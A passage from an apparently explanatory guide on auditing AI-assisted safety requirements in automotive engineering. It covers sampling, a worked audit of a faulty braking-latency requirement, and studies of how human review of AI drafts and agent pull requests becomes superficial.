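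Safety-related records need a separate sample. Suppose they make up a tenth of the trail and 10% of them lack their passages, while all other records are sound. Then 1% of the trail is faulty, and a sample of 59 records from the whole trail has a 55% chance of containing no faulty record. If all 59 are safety-related, the chance of missing the fault falls to 0.2%.

The sample of safety-related records should also be larger, because a single fault in them can matter more. A sample of 299 records from the whole trail would include only about 30 safety-related ones, enough to claim a fault rate below 9.5% for that group. The auditor could instead check 299 safety-related records and 59 others. If a baseline contains only 40 AI-drafted safety requirements, it's simplest to check them all.

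Auditors in the German car industry should be able to follow this reasoning. *AI Competencies by Role*, from the VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC), expects auditors of quality management systems to understand samples, trends and outliers and to evaluate AI results critically.

### An audit interview on REQ-217

Suppose an internal auditor had sampled REQ-217 in May 2027, a month before the test engineer noticed the wrong limit. The auditor would have started from the released requirement and asked the team for the evidence for each step back to the source.

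| Auditor's question | Evidence shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What did you release, and who drafted it? | REQ-217, version 1, in baseline BL-31, marked as AI-assisted and linked to review RV-5102 | Link works |
| Who accepted it, and on what grounds? | RV-5102: reviewer E-087 compared the limit with passage 2 | Reviewer did not request the draft; opened no other source |
| Did the model write this text? | Third inference of TR-88213, digest 3d92… | Digest matches; no edits |
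| What was in the model's input? | Full stored input, 4,586 tokens; template version 14 | Agrees with the vendor's token count |
| Where does 150 ms come from? | Passage 2: brake interface specification, revision C, clause 4.3.2 | Same number; no other passage has a latency limit |
| Was revision C in force? | Revision history in the document management system | No. Revision D was in force and sets 120 ms |

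The auditor opens the last source directly, because the assistant's copy of the status is part of what the audit is testing. The auditor also asks E-087 to repeat the review on screen, which is more informative than asking whether the reviewer checked the limit. E-087 opens the form and compares the two numbers, and the auditor can see that the form doesn't show a revision. The written finding could read:

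REQ-217, version 1, limits braking latency to 150 ms. Revision D of the brake interface specification, in force on the day of the review, sets the limit at 120 ms, but the reviewer checked the requirement against revision C. The review form did not show the revision, and version 4 of the review procedure does not require reviewers to check it. The supplier must correct the requirement and examine all other accepted drafts that used revision C. The records from retrieval to baseline were complete and unaltered.

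The trail therefore passes the audit even though the requirement fails. The engineers who investigate the finding still need to determine why the search selected revision C.

A hazard analysis would be harder to audit, because the error may be a hazard that nobody listed. Siddique (*The Competence Shadow*, 2026) points out that two tables of failure modes can look identical even though engineers worked out one themselves and accepted the other from an assistant. Siddique suggests asking who did the first analysis, whether the assistant has performed well enough on similar tasks, and how much of the content came from the assistant. Timestamps help answer the first question if the engineers saved their own list before opening the assistant's.

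Siddique's model illustrates why the order of work could matter. If engineers alone find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%, engineers who start from the AI's list end up with only 68%, because the list narrows their search and management gives them less time. Siddique chose the values behind the 68% for illustration rather than measuring them. The example is therefore a reason to ask which came first, but it doesn't show that a particular analysis is incomplete.

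### Typical findings

Some problems recur often enough that an auditor can look for their signs.

| Finding | Sign |
|---|---|
| Missing system prompts | Stored inputs are shorter than the vendor's token counts, often by the same amount each time |
| Undocumented model change | The response names a new model version, or outputs suddenly become longer, with no change record for that date |
| Shared account | One staff number is active at two sites at once, or for 20 hours a day |
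| Approval seconds after generation | The reviewer accepted a draft before anyone could have opened its sources |
| Unlogged use of an outside chatbot | A long text appears in the database all at once, with no trace and no similar output in the trail |

These signs are only leads, since the long text may come from an engineer's own notes and a sudden change in output length may come from a new template. Interviews are often better than searches for finding out whether engineers use outside chatbots. Engineers who would deny breaking a rule may readily explain what they do when the assistant is down.

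People may also share accounts with AI agents. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup where AI agents' pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) may come from a colleague's account. The records couldn't show when an agent had prepared a pull request, so the researchers had to ask the company's two engineers whether they knew.

Many auditors will find no trail to test. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, and only 41 (20%) reported logging or auditing the agents' actions.

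### Whether approvals show real review

An approval after four seconds is good evidence that nobody checked the sources, but a long delay is weak evidence that someone did. Almost three and a half hours passed between the draft of REQ-217 and its acceptance, but the reviewer may have had it open for only the last minute. The software should therefore record when the reviewer opened the draft and each source.

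*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading elapsed time can be as a measure of careful review. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in open-source projects. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The longer times alone would suggest that the reviewers had become more careful, but they also wrote 22% fewer comments in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

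Yu and colleagues think the requests waited longer in a queue and then got less attention. The requests hadn't become smaller, and approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. However, the study didn't measure code quality. If the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable, so habituation is plausible but unproven.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in which 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. If they couldn't fully verify a change, 43.9% would block it if it was AI-written, compared with 19.4% if a human wrote it. The paper also describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling the code as AI-written had no clear effect, but greater complexity led them to accept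 more incorrect revisions. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's stated caution as evidence of what the reviewer did.

Care in one task also does not guarantee care in another. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not a significant difference. The 65 developers working on safety-critical systems reported such approvals more often than the rest for six of seven types of action. In another survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of 116 respondents read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and nearly all had accepted code with a subtle bug at least once.

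What a reviewer looked at is more informative than how long the review took. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers corrected a wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line exposing it. In all 16 reviews where they let the error through, they had never looked at such a line. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. For REQ-217, the line that exposed the error was in revision D. A record that the reviewer opened "a source" would have looked reassuring even if it was a different revision, so the log has to name the revision.

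A low edit rate, like a long run of acceptances, can mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers aren't checking them carefully. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the rate at which people overrule a system to the system's measured error rate. If 4% of drafts are known to be wrong, the chance that 300 random drafts contain no error is about 1 in 200,000, so 300 consecutive acceptances without an edit deserve a closer look.

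The number of corrections can rise even as review gets worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) separates the errors that reviewers catch from those they miss. Suppose one draft in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of errors when they receive 10 drafts a day but only 40% when they receive 60. With 60 drafts, they catch 2.4 errors a day instead of 0.9, which looks like progress, but they miss 3.6 instead of 0.1. The paper also cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

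Engineers who know that management watches review times and edit rates can raise both without reviewing more carefully. They can leave a draft open during lunch, or replace "deliver" with "send" to register an edit. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily indicate good oversight and recommends examining individual cases as well. The supplier should use review times and edit rates to choose which reviews to examine, and should never set targets for either figure.

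Checks that use planted errors are harder to pass with a superficial review. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes a similar method used by producers of test questions, who mix items with known ratings into reviewers' work and flag reviewers who pass everything. However, reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and *Counting the Bandages* notes that such errors can overstate how well reviews detect natural ones.

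The supplier can check the results against real errors by recording when someone found each one, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for AI-generated research outputs. The paper's categories are during review, after review but before production, and after production. The error in REQ-217 would count as found after review. If such errors become more common while reviewers still catch nearly every planted error, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.
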